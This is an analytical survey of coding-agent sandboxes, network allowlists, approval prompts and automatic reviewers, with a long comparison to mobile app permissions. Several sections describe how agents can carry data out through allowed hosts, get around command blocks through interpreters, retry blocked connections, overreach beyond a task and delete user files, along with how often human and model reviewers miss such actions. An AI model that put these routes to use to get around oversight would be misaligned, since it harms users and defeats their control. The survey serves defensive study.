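Copilot's agent runs on GitHub's servers and proposes its changes in a pull request, a page where people review them. If the firewall blocks a connection, GitHub adds a warning there with the address and the command that tried to reach it. Southampton's users had to report this information by hand. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation's administrators can now set the firewall and allowlist for all their projects and stop individual projects from adding entries. By default, each project's administrators still choose its settings and may turn the firewall off.

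Claude Code's shell sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If the computer lacks software that the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed another setting. On a Mac, Codex instead refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen limits, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would also support refusal.

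When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. The user normally sees a prompt, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the second run. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid repeated prompts may not realise that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.

OpenShell can be so strict that an agent doesn't work at all. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists Claude Code as fully covered by the rules supplied with the standard sandbox image, OpenCode as partly covered and Codex as not covered. Without a custom policy, the proxy blocks Codex's calls to the model it runs on.

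Most of the gaps come from tools that run outside the shell. The harness starts some MCP servers as separate programs on the user's computer, with the user's full access. Others run on another company's computers. The user's proxy can block the agent from contacting these servers, but it can't control what they contact next. To cover the local servers, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary surrounds every local tool.

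Built-in web tools have their own access rules. Codex's web search normally reads from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the model can read material from the web even when its commands are offline. The shell's allowlist doesn't apply to Claude Code's web fetcher, but if a user permanently allows the fetcher to read a site, sandboxed shell commands may connect to that site too.

### Upgrading one library

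Suppose an agent has to upgrade a payments library in a Python project. It needs the package registry for the new version, a code host for the release notes and source, the vendor's documentation site, and the vendor's API for a test payment. These four services use five hosts, because Python's registry keeps its index at pypi.org and its files at files.pythonhosted.org. All the traffic goes through the shell, and the agent tries each service once.

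| Rule | Services refused | Entries opened that the task does not use |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Codex's preset list (71 entries) | 2 of 4 | 68 |
| Hand-made list (5 hosts) | 0 of 4 | 0 |

With no access, the agent can edit the code using what the model already knows but cannot install the new version or test it. Users of Codex cloud had this problem with ordinary installs. In another forum thread, *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, someone suggested moving the install command to the setup script. That works for packages the project already lists, but in an upgrade the agent may not know which version it needs until setup has finished.

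Codex's preset list, called "Common dependencies", includes the registry and GitHub but not the vendor's two sites. The agent can install the library and read its source, but the test payment fails. The count of 68 unused entries assumes that each entry also covers its subdomains, since Python downloads would not work otherwise. The 68 include registries for Ruby, Rust and Perl, the sites of several Linux distributions, and google.com. The user can add the vendor's sites, but the unused entries stay open throughout the task.

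The hand-made list looks perfect because the example states in advance what the agent will need. Someone writing a real list would have to know that Python's registry uses two hosts. An upgrade can also require a file from a host that isn't on the list, in which case the proxy refuses the request and the install fails. OpenAI says it supplies preset lists because finding the right domains "might take some trial and error".

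Lists for a single programming language fall between these two. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* describes sets such as "python" or "rust" that users can select in a separate product, which runs agents as scheduled workflows. A Python project then doesn't have to allow access to the Ruby registry. Even these sets are broader than one task needs. GitHub's documentation shows at least ten entries for Python alone in Copilot's recommended list, and the upgrade uses two of those hosts.

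OpenShell can narrow the registry rule further by limiting which programs can use it. In an example from NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, only pip and uv, which install packages, can contact the two Python registry hosts. The agent can still run both programs.

For most people, a preset list is a sensible compromise. Copilot and Claude Code's cloud sessions start with one by default. NVIDIA says the default tier of NemoClaw, its set of ready-made configurations for OpenShell, adds package registries and web search. Ranum expected the administrator to decide what to allow, but in these products the maker has decided, without knowing the user's task.

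### Why an allowed host can still carry data out

The hand-made list in the example allows only necessary hosts, but one of them is GitHub. Anyone can open an account there and publish files, and the host name is the same for every account, so a proxy that checks only the host name cannot distinguish the user's own project from a stranger's. The same is true of large cloud storage services and many package registries. NVIDIA describes each allowed destination as a potential path for exfiltration, and Anthropic gives the same warning about broad domains such as github.com.

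Content coming in from an allowed host is also a risk, because strangers can publish instructions for an agent there. *Policies*, part of Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes, says that allowing github.com permits all the content there, including what other users have written.

The number of hosts on an allowlist is therefore a poor measure of exposure. Removing 68 little-used entries may reduce the risk less than restricting GitHub would. Firewalls that left the web's port open had the same weakness, which host allowlists have reduced but not removed.

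Wildcards make this problem worse because they let one entry cover every host under a name. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own cloud agents, tells customers to allow the one Amazon storage host that receives its agents' screenshots and logs. It warns them not to use a wildcard for the region's storage, because a prompt-injected agent could then reach every customer's storage there. The preset list that Anthropic publishes for its cloud sessions includes a wildcard for all of amazonaws.com, which covers those hosts and many more. A list meant for everyone probably has to include much of Amazon's cloud, since so much software is hosted there, but a user with sensitive data would do better with a shorter list.

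### Read-only rules, paths, credentials and logs

Codex cloud can limit requests to GET and two similar methods, which blocks ordinary uploads. This limit is useful but incomplete, because the address in a GET request can contain private text. It also blocks some legitimate reading, because some requests that only read data use other methods. Git, the standard version-control program, uses POST to download code from GitHub. The rules in a March 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* allow the POST request that Git uses to download but not the one it uses to upload. In the library example, a plain read-only rule would let the agent install the package and read the release notes, but it would block a Git download and probably the test payment.

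Path rules deal more directly with shared hosts, because they can name one project on a host. If a web address is on the allowlist, Copilot's firewall permits only that path and those below it. Whoever writes the rules has to know how each service arranges its addresses. Some APIs also use the same path for every request and put the action in the contents, so a path rule can't allow one action and block another. GraphQL, a query language that GitHub and others support, works this way. OpenShell can read GraphQL requests and apply rules to them. Anthropic's cloud proxy for GitHub rejects them, so the usual GitHub commands for pull requests and issues fail there. The agent has to use an older interface and cannot use GitHub features that exist only in GraphQL.

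Decrypting traffic to read methods and paths can cause other failures. Some services require the client's own certificate, so OpenShell has to pass their traffic through without reading it.

The same cloud proxy also limits the agent's credentials. The virtual machine holds a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub token after a request leaves the machine. The proxy serves API requests only for projects that the user has attached to the session. It rejects branch deletions but does not limit which branches the agent may update. This comes closer to least privilege than allowing a host name does, because the proxy distinguishes between projects and between some actions within them, but it required special software for one service, GitHub.

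For other services, Anthropic lets users store a key that its proxy adds to requests after they leave the machine. Storing a key also gives the agent access to the key's hosts, even if they are not on the allowlist. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) presented three prototype sandboxes with a similar feature. An agent that never sees a key cannot reveal it, but it can still use the key at the permitted host. Hiding the key also does not protect the other files the agent can read.

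The remaining approach is to build the list from logged traffic, as Southampton did. NVIDIA suggests starting with very few rules and using the record of refused connections to find what is missing. Logs work well for an agent that repeats one job, such as a nightly test run, but are less useful for one that gets a different task every day, because they show only what past tasks needed. A list built this way also tends to grow. In OpenShell, a host that an operator approves stays on the list as long as the sandbox exists.

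Claude Code can avoid this growth when it runs with both its sandbox and its automatic reviewer. The agent names the hosts that each command needs, and the reviewer considers the hosts and the command together. If the reviewer approves, those hosts are open only while that command runs. In the library example, the registry would be open during the install and closed during the test payment. This is the narrowest of these arrangements, but it relies on a model's judgment instead of a list that a person has checked.

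### How often the limits stop an agent

Documentation from OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and NVIDIA describes common failures but not how often they occur. The best figures come from *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents in restricted environments. Under a strict policy based on NIST guidance, 675 of 2,051 trials (33%) had at least one blocked action. Limits on outbound connections affected 500 trials, more than limits on privileges (283) or files (158).

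Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections, mostly because the agent kept trying, while those that hit the privilege limit averaged 1.4 refusals. An agent may retry or look for a workaround where a person would complain, so whoever could correct the rule may never hear about the problem. This makes Copilot's warning in the pull request more valuable.

The refusals were concentrated in a few tasks. Of 88 tasks with complete records, 14 had no blocked actions, while five produced half the total. One of the five was building the graphics program POV-Ray, and another was counting the tokens in a dataset. Most users would therefore learn little about their own work from an average refusal rate.

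Among tasks that the policy affected, failed trials also had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. *Permission Denied* treats this as an association, and a struggling agent might try more actions. The policy was also stricter than the defaults of most products, so its 33% figure is not an estimate for Copilot or Codex.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) retested code written by agents in an environment that lacked some software modules. Four tasks were ineligible because their reference solutions failed under this restriction. In 2 of the 59 eligible tasks, code that had passed the ordinary tests failed one of three restricted runs. Both failures involved the same crash, which also occurred once in the unrestricted environment, so the restriction may not have caused them.

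## Mobile app permissions: making the user decide

The makers of coding agents mostly write the allowlist themselves. Phone makers could not write one for hundreds of thousands of apps from developers they knew little about, so they left much of the decision to the user. Researchers have since observed these decisions and counted how often users refuse permission.

### Apps that start with little

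A desktop program traditionally ran with all the access of the person who started it. A game could read that person's letters and send them to a stranger, because the person was allowed to do both.

Android, Google's phone system, treats each app as a separate user with few privileges. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) explain that an app can open only its own files by default. To use the camera or the contacts list, it has to call the system, which checks whether the app has the matching permission. The version they studied had 134 permissions in three levels. "Normal" permissions covered actions that could annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. "Dangerous" permissions covered private data and spending money. The most powerful permissions were in effect reserved for apps that came with the phone.

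The iPhone also confined its apps, but at first it asked users about little besides location. Apple relied mainly on its own staff, who reviewed every app before it went on sale.

### Android's list at installation

Under Android's first design, the developer listed the app's permissions in a file packaged with the app. When a user pressed "Download", the store showed the list, and the user could accept all of it or cancel. Android did not ask again. According to Google's documentation, this was because "over-prompting the user causes the user to start saying 'OK'" to everything.

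The developer therefore wrote the allowlist and the user approved it. To find out whether developers asked for more permissions than they needed, Felt and colleagues first worked out which functions required each permission. They modified Android to log every permission check, then ran tests that covered 85% of the functions an app can call. Their tool, Stowaway, searched an app's code for calls to these functions and compared the permissions they required with the ones the developer had requested.

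Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (36%) for requesting permissions they did not use. In a separate sample of 40 apps, it flagged 18, and a manual check confirmed 17 of them. Of the flagged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Much of this over-granting came from confusion. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for 78 functions, while the tests found 1,259 that needed one. Developers guessed from the permissions' names or copied advice from message boards. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege, but also noted an incentive to request too much. An app did not update automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer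 could keep later updates automatic by requesting extra permissions at the start.

Users were supposed to notice when an app asked for more permissions than it needed. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users for *Android Permissions*, and 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. Of the 24 whose attention they could classify, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who did not look said they used to.

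Few people understood the list even when they read it. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 people answered all three questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half the answers were at least partly right. The store's large category headings misled people. Permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

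In the interviews, only nine of 25 people correctly said whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. To be sure that an app cannot do something, a user has to know that doing it requires a separate permission and that the app lacks that permission. The list showed only what Android would allow, so users could not tell how much default-deny was protecting them.

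The list did help some people. Five of the 25 could describe a time they had decided against an app because of its permissions, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. So a careful minority might have protected others by complaining in public.

### Asking at the moment of use

In February 2012 a developer named Arun Thampi noticed that the iPhone app for Path, a small social network, was sending his entire address book to the company's servers. Reporters soon found that other popular apps uploaded contacts too. iPhones then let every app read the address book, so these apps had not bypassed any protection, and Apple's reviewers had approved them. After members of Congress wrote to Apple, the company said apps would need the user's explicit permission. Starting with iOS 6, released that September, apps needed permission to read contacts, calendars, reminders or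 photos.

Android kept its list for three more years. A version released in 2013 contained a hidden screen where users could switch off individual permissions, but Google removed it within months. Android 6 (2015) adopted a design close to Apple's. The developer still declares the permissions, but the user can install the app without approving the dangerous ones. When the app first needs one, it asks Android to show a prompt, and the user allows or denies the permission. Android remembers the answer until the user changes it in the settings. The app has to keep working after a refusal, which developers had not needed to plan for when users accepted everything at once.

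Shortly before this change, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) tested how well one prompt could represent what an app does later. Thirty-six people used modified Android phones as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for resources protected by permissions, and 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running. In 60% of cases the screen was off.

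Apps accessed sensitive data too often for the phone to ask the user every time. Looking only at location, text messages and browser history, the researchers found that apps obtained such data about 5,100 times a day per person, or once every 17 seconds. But asking only at first use has a weakness too, because the user sees the prompt while using the app and the permission also covers what the app does in the background. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* tested this with a mock app and found that people who had seen the app use a resource after they tapped a button did not expect it to use the same resource in the background.

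At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed people screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. People said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests they were asked about (35%), most often because the app did not seem to need the data. Their answers did not actually block anything, though, so nobody had to use an app that stopped working as a result. An earlier research system, AppFence, withheld data from apps or gave them fake data, and it broke features in a third of the apps its designers tested.

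### What people refused

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, recorded real decisions, which could have this consequence. They recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions through online advertisements and paid each $10 to run a monitoring app on their own phone for 30 days. The app logged 36,152 permission decisions and sometimes asked participants for their reasons straight afterwards.

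People refused 16.7% of requests, less than half the share that Wijesekera's participants said they would have blocked. The studies covered different permissions and different people, so the drawbacks of refusing may explain only part of the gap. Refusal rates ranged from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone, and from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong.

Many of these decisions seem to have involved some thought. People refused 12% of the requests they had expected and 27% of those they had not. Common reasons for refusing were that they did not use the feature or that the app should not need the permission. The overall refusal rate was close to the 16% found in an earlier American study, so there is little sign that people had become worn down. But the average participant made only 21 decisions in a month, and a programmer whose agent asks for approval before each command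 could face that many in an hour.

Some apps explain why they need a permission before Android shows its own prompt. In the study's best-known result, people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that did not, which suggests that explaining a request roughly halves the refusal rate.

The comparison leaves out many refusals, however. The app's message often has a "Not now" button, and if the user presses it, the app may never trigger Android's prompt, so the study did not count a refusal. Cao and colleagues found 540 such cases in English alone, against 1,804 explained requests that reached a decision. Counting them would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. They kept the original figures because the problem affected only 15% of apps, but those are the apps that gave explanations. The result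 therefore can't show that explanations persuade people, because explanations may just move the refusal to an earlier screen.

Developers have a reason to ask on the app's own screen before showing the system prompt. An iPhone app can show Apple's prompt for a given permission only once, and recent versions of Android stop showing a prompt after the user has denied it twice. A refusal on the app's own screen doesn't count towards either limit, so the app can ask again the next day.

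### Ways around a refusal

An app can also pressure users to grant a permission by not working without it. In Cao's study, people gave "I think the app won't work otherwise" as a reason for 25% of the permissions they granted, though the study did not check whether they were right. When permissions were listed at installation, every app could make users choose between accepting the whole list and going without the app. Prompts at the moment of use let users refuse one permission and keep the app, but only if the developer had designed it to work without that permission.

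Some developers put off the new prompts. Android 6 still used the installation list for apps built for earlier versions, so a developer could keep the old all-or-nothing choice by continuing to build for those versions. *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019) found that some apps did this strategically and did worse in the app store as a result. Google Play ended this option in 2018 by requiring new apps and updates to be built for a recent version of Android.

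Other apps obtained the data without the permission. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) ran 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store on monitored phones, using software that tapped the screen at random. They decrypted the apps' traffic and looked for data that the sending app had no permission to read. When they found some, they examined the app's code to see how it got the data, then searched the other apps for the same code.

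| Data | How apps got it without permission | Apps caught sending it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI, a number that identifies the phone | A file on shared storage, left by another app that had permission | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's network hardware address | A system call that Android did not guard | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal location | An unguarded system file, or the router itself | 5 | 355 |
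| Precise location | Coordinates stored in the user's photos | 1 | 1 |

The last column overstates the problem, because many of the apps that contained the code also had the relevant permission. Of the 12,408 apps in the second row, only 748 lacked it. The number of apps observed bypassing the permission is a minimum, since random tapping misses much of what an app can do. But it is a very small share of the 88,113 apps tested, which suggests that most apps went through the permission system.

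Most of the code was in software libraries from outside companies, which developers had added to their apps, for example to show advertisements. A library has all the permissions of the app that contains it. The library from OpenX, an advertising company, first tried to get the router's address in the permitted way and read the unguarded file only after Android denied access. Reardon and colleagues thought it was hard to find an innocent explanation for such cases, but accepted that Shutterfly, the photo app in the last row, may not have been meant to learn anyone's location.

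In each case Android enforced the permission on the official route to the data but left another route open. It refused access by default only to the resources its designers had put behind a permission, so a shared folder or system file that nobody had thought of as private remained open to every app. Google announced fixes for many of these problems in Android 10, but they did not help people whose phones could not run it.

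Apple's tracking prompt had a similar result. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, which let companies recognise the same person in different apps. Apps could read it unless the user had opted out. From April 2021, Apple required apps to ask first, so the default changed from allow to deny. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the new rules. They found that Apple blocked the identifier when users refused. But the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and some worked out a substitute identifier from other details of the phone. Apple's rules forbid this, but apps need many of those details for ordinary purposes, so the phone can't simply withhold them.

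### Internet access without a prompt

Nearly all of these methods relied on the app's ability to send the data somewhere. Android has a permission for Internet access, and the core of the operating system enforces it, so an app without the permission cannot open a connection. Under the first design, the installation list showed this permission as "Full Internet access". In the 2012 survey, 41% of those asked about it knew that it let an app send information to its maker's server, and a third said they did not know what it meant. Felt and colleagues suggested replacing the label with "use your data plan", which would have warned people about the cost but not about their data leaving the phone.

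Since Android 6, Internet access has been a normal permission. The developer declares it, Android grants it at installation without asking the user, and the standard settings have no switch to revoke it. In most countries, iPhone apps can also use the Internet without asking the user. Android is still technically default-deny, because an app that does not declare the permission gets no connection. But the developer alone decides whether to declare it, and almost every app has some use for the Internet.

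A prompt would probably have achieved little. If nearly every app asks for the same permission and most would be useless without it, people will learn to accept, as they did with the permission list shown at installation. Even a careful user could only have let an app contact every destination or none. Someone who gives a weather app their location cannot restrict the app to sending it only to the weather service.

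Mobile permissions, the best-known move to default-deny, restricted what apps could read but left outbound access open. The allowlisting proxies around coding agents do roughly the reverse, letting the agent read a whole project but restricting where it can connect.

The Internet permission also lets an app accept connections from other programs on the same phone. In June 2025, researchers from IMDEA Networks, Radboud University and KU Leuven disclosed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had used this to track people. Millions of websites contain tracking code from one of the two companies. When someone opened such a site in an Android browser, the code passed an identifier to the company's app on the same phone. Meta's apps were Facebook and Instagram, where people were usually logged in, so Meta could link the visit to a name. The method worked even in the browser's private mode. The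 apps used only the Internet permission, which Android grants without a prompt. Meta stopped doing this around the time of the disclosure, and Chrome now asks before a website connects to programs on the user's device or local network.

The connection never left the phone, so a firewall at the edge of a network could not have blocked it. Reardon's team had found a related weakness in home networks. A remote-control app requested the Wi-Fi router's address, and the router supplied it because it accepted requests from any device on the home network.

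### Fewer requests and shorter grants

Google has also tried to get developers to request fewer permissions. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a warning that Google Play began showing developers in August 2017. For each app, Google's software uses app descriptions and the way people browse the store to find 150 to 200 others that do a similar job. If the app requests a permission that fewer than 1% of these others request (Google later raised the limit to 3%), the developer sees a warning in the test report that Google produces before the app is published. The developer can ignore the warning, which includes a notice that unnecessary permissions can make an app less visible in the store.

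By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of the apps had dropped at least one permission. Many would have done so anyway, since 45% of about 12,000 apps that Google tracked with equally unusual permissions also dropped one, although their developers did not receive the test reports. The 14-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the warning's effect, but it is still uncertain because Google did not assign the warnings at random, and developers who use the test reports may be more careful to begin with.

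The developers also kept 80% of the permissions that Google had questioned. The share they removed ranged from 7% for the camera to 65% for the list of accounts on the phone. But they removed about 46,000 other permissions from the same apps, perhaps because the warning led them to review the whole list. Peddinti and colleagues, who all worked at Google, acknowledge that the method fails if a whole category of apps asks for too much, because each app then looks normal beside its competitors.

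The warning took no time or attention from users, and it went to the developers, who knew what the app's code did. Google based it on a comparison with hundreds of other apps, which few developers could have made themselves. Southampton's staff, by contrast, had to survey their users to learn what was normal.

Another way to avoid asking for a permission is to let the user's own action grant the access. An app that opens the phone's camera app receives the picture the user takes and needs no access to the camera itself. Photo pickers on recent phones similarly give the app only the pictures the user selects. Neither needs a separate permission prompt, because taking or choosing the photo is already part of the task. This does not work when an app needs continued access while the user does something else, as when it records the route of a run.

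For those cases, phone makers have made grants narrower or shorter. Android 10 let users allow location only while they were using the app, and in Cao's study people with that version chose this option for two-thirds of the location requests they granted. They also said they would have preferred to grant 24% of all permissions only temporarily. Android 11 (2020) added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera. Users get another prompt the next time, so this option suits apps they seldom open.

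Automatic expiry needs no decision from the user. Android 11 began to withdraw permissions from apps the user had not opened for several months, and Google later extended this to phones running Android 6 or later. Few people would have done the same by hand. The participants in Cao's study withdrew permissions in the settings only about 1,200 times in a month, or less than once per person, and they used the settings more often to grant permissions than to withdraw them. If someone returns to an app after its permissions have expired, the app has to ask again, so a mistaken expiry adds only one prompt. An app that someone opens every day keeps all the access they gave it, including any it never needed.

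## Approval prompts for agents, and software that replaces them

A phone prompt covers a fixed resource, such as the microphone, but an agent's approval prompt covers a command the model has just written, and the next command may be quite different. Many programmers approve nearly everything, write rules that suppress the prompts, or switch to bypass mode, in which the agent acts without approval. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer automatic reviewers that respond to approval requests in the user's place.

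### How one answer becomes a standing rule

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) records what happens when a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file just outside the project folder. The model proposes a short script that checks that the file exists, changes the word with the editing program sed, and searches the file to confirm the change. A harness compares each proposed command with its rules, which come from both the maker and the user. It runs the command if a rule allows it and sends the model a refusal if a rule forbids it. No rule allows or forbids this script, so Codex shows it to the user and asks whether to run it.

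The user can say yes or no, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin with "sed -i". The request concerned one word in one file, but this rule would cover edits to any file. A rule that matched only the whole script would be safer but almost useless, because the agent is unlikely to write the same script again. Even for simple file tasks, Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters.

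Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that prompts the user about the file instead of the command. The user's answer applies to that file whichever program accesses it. Across 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task, against 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for GitHub's Copilot and 2.2 for Google's Gemini. Codex also averaged 0.4, because its sandbox let it change project files without the user's approval.

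YoloFS is a research system. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic and commercial designs.

### Why allowing Python allows nearly everything

Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in a programming language. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" checks only that word. If a user has forbidden rm, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with Python. It can also use Python to read an access token, send it to a website, or start any other program on the computer, including rm. The harness doesn't receive these steps as separate commands, so only a sandbox or the limits of the user's own account can stop them.

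In Codex, a rule that always allows certain commands can also let them run outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex instance with its protections off.

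Anthropic reported in its August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that in June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. The share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. If these are shares of all active users, nearly half had in effect allowed any command. If they are shares of the users who had written rules, about 24% of active users had done so.

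Wool found the same kind of over-granting in firewalls, where one rule near the top let some machines connect anywhere. An agent's user can create such a rule more easily, sometimes with one click while doing other work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement. Anthropic reported 93% in March. When Claude Code instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

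Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. But most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but plans describe the work in ordinary language before it starts, and users may reject one because they would prefer a different design. A programmer who rejects many plans is clearly reading them, but may not be looking for danger.

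### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, and Anthropic compared them with its automatic reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

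| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. A system that required approval from both would have blocked only six more commands than the reviewer alone.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. The cause is probably fatigue, but if the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall reflects a change in who was answering.

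The testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt, and knows better which commands belong in the project. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment is good evidence that competent people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine prompts, but weaker evidence about how often an engineer would miss one on a company's live database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so a reviewer that works from a list of dangerous actions can catch them more easily than real overreach, which can look like part of the task.

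Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who use manual approval may do different work.

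### When people do better

People blocked far more in a smaller test with a different design, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

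Each prompt in Yan's test described the action in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so people had less chance to get used to saying yes. Their answers varied with the action. Of the people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

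For a second group, a model screened the actions and sent the doubtful ones to the participant for approval. It sent all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A model that flags every overreaching action can therefore still prevent only about half of them if a person makes the final decision.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, mostly because they approved two-thirds of the ones they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The rules still show that most people put off the decision when they had the chance to make it in advance.

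### What developers say, and what goes wrong

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action. 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

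Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as the others to often approve some actions without close review (61% against 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and also approve more actions.

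Many developers seem to save their attention for riskier requests rather than stop reviewing altogether. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee said that careful review defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These habits are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless command is reasonable.

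This strategy fails when a dangerous command looks routine. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks ordinary, but the script can contain any code. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's part in approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, with some reports having both causes.

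In another case, a Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the victims could recover, the damage was at least partly permanent. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often approval fails.

### A reviewer in two stages

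The automatic reviewer in Claude Code judges only some actions. The harness lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer unless the user has a narrow rule that allows them. While the reviewer is on, the harness ignores rules that allow whole interpreters, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started with this reviewer turned on.

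The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain injected instructions. A separate check scans tool output and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

In the first stage, the reviewer answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. The first stage is fast and uses little compute, and the second corrects many of its false alarms.

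Anthropic tested the reviewer in March on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

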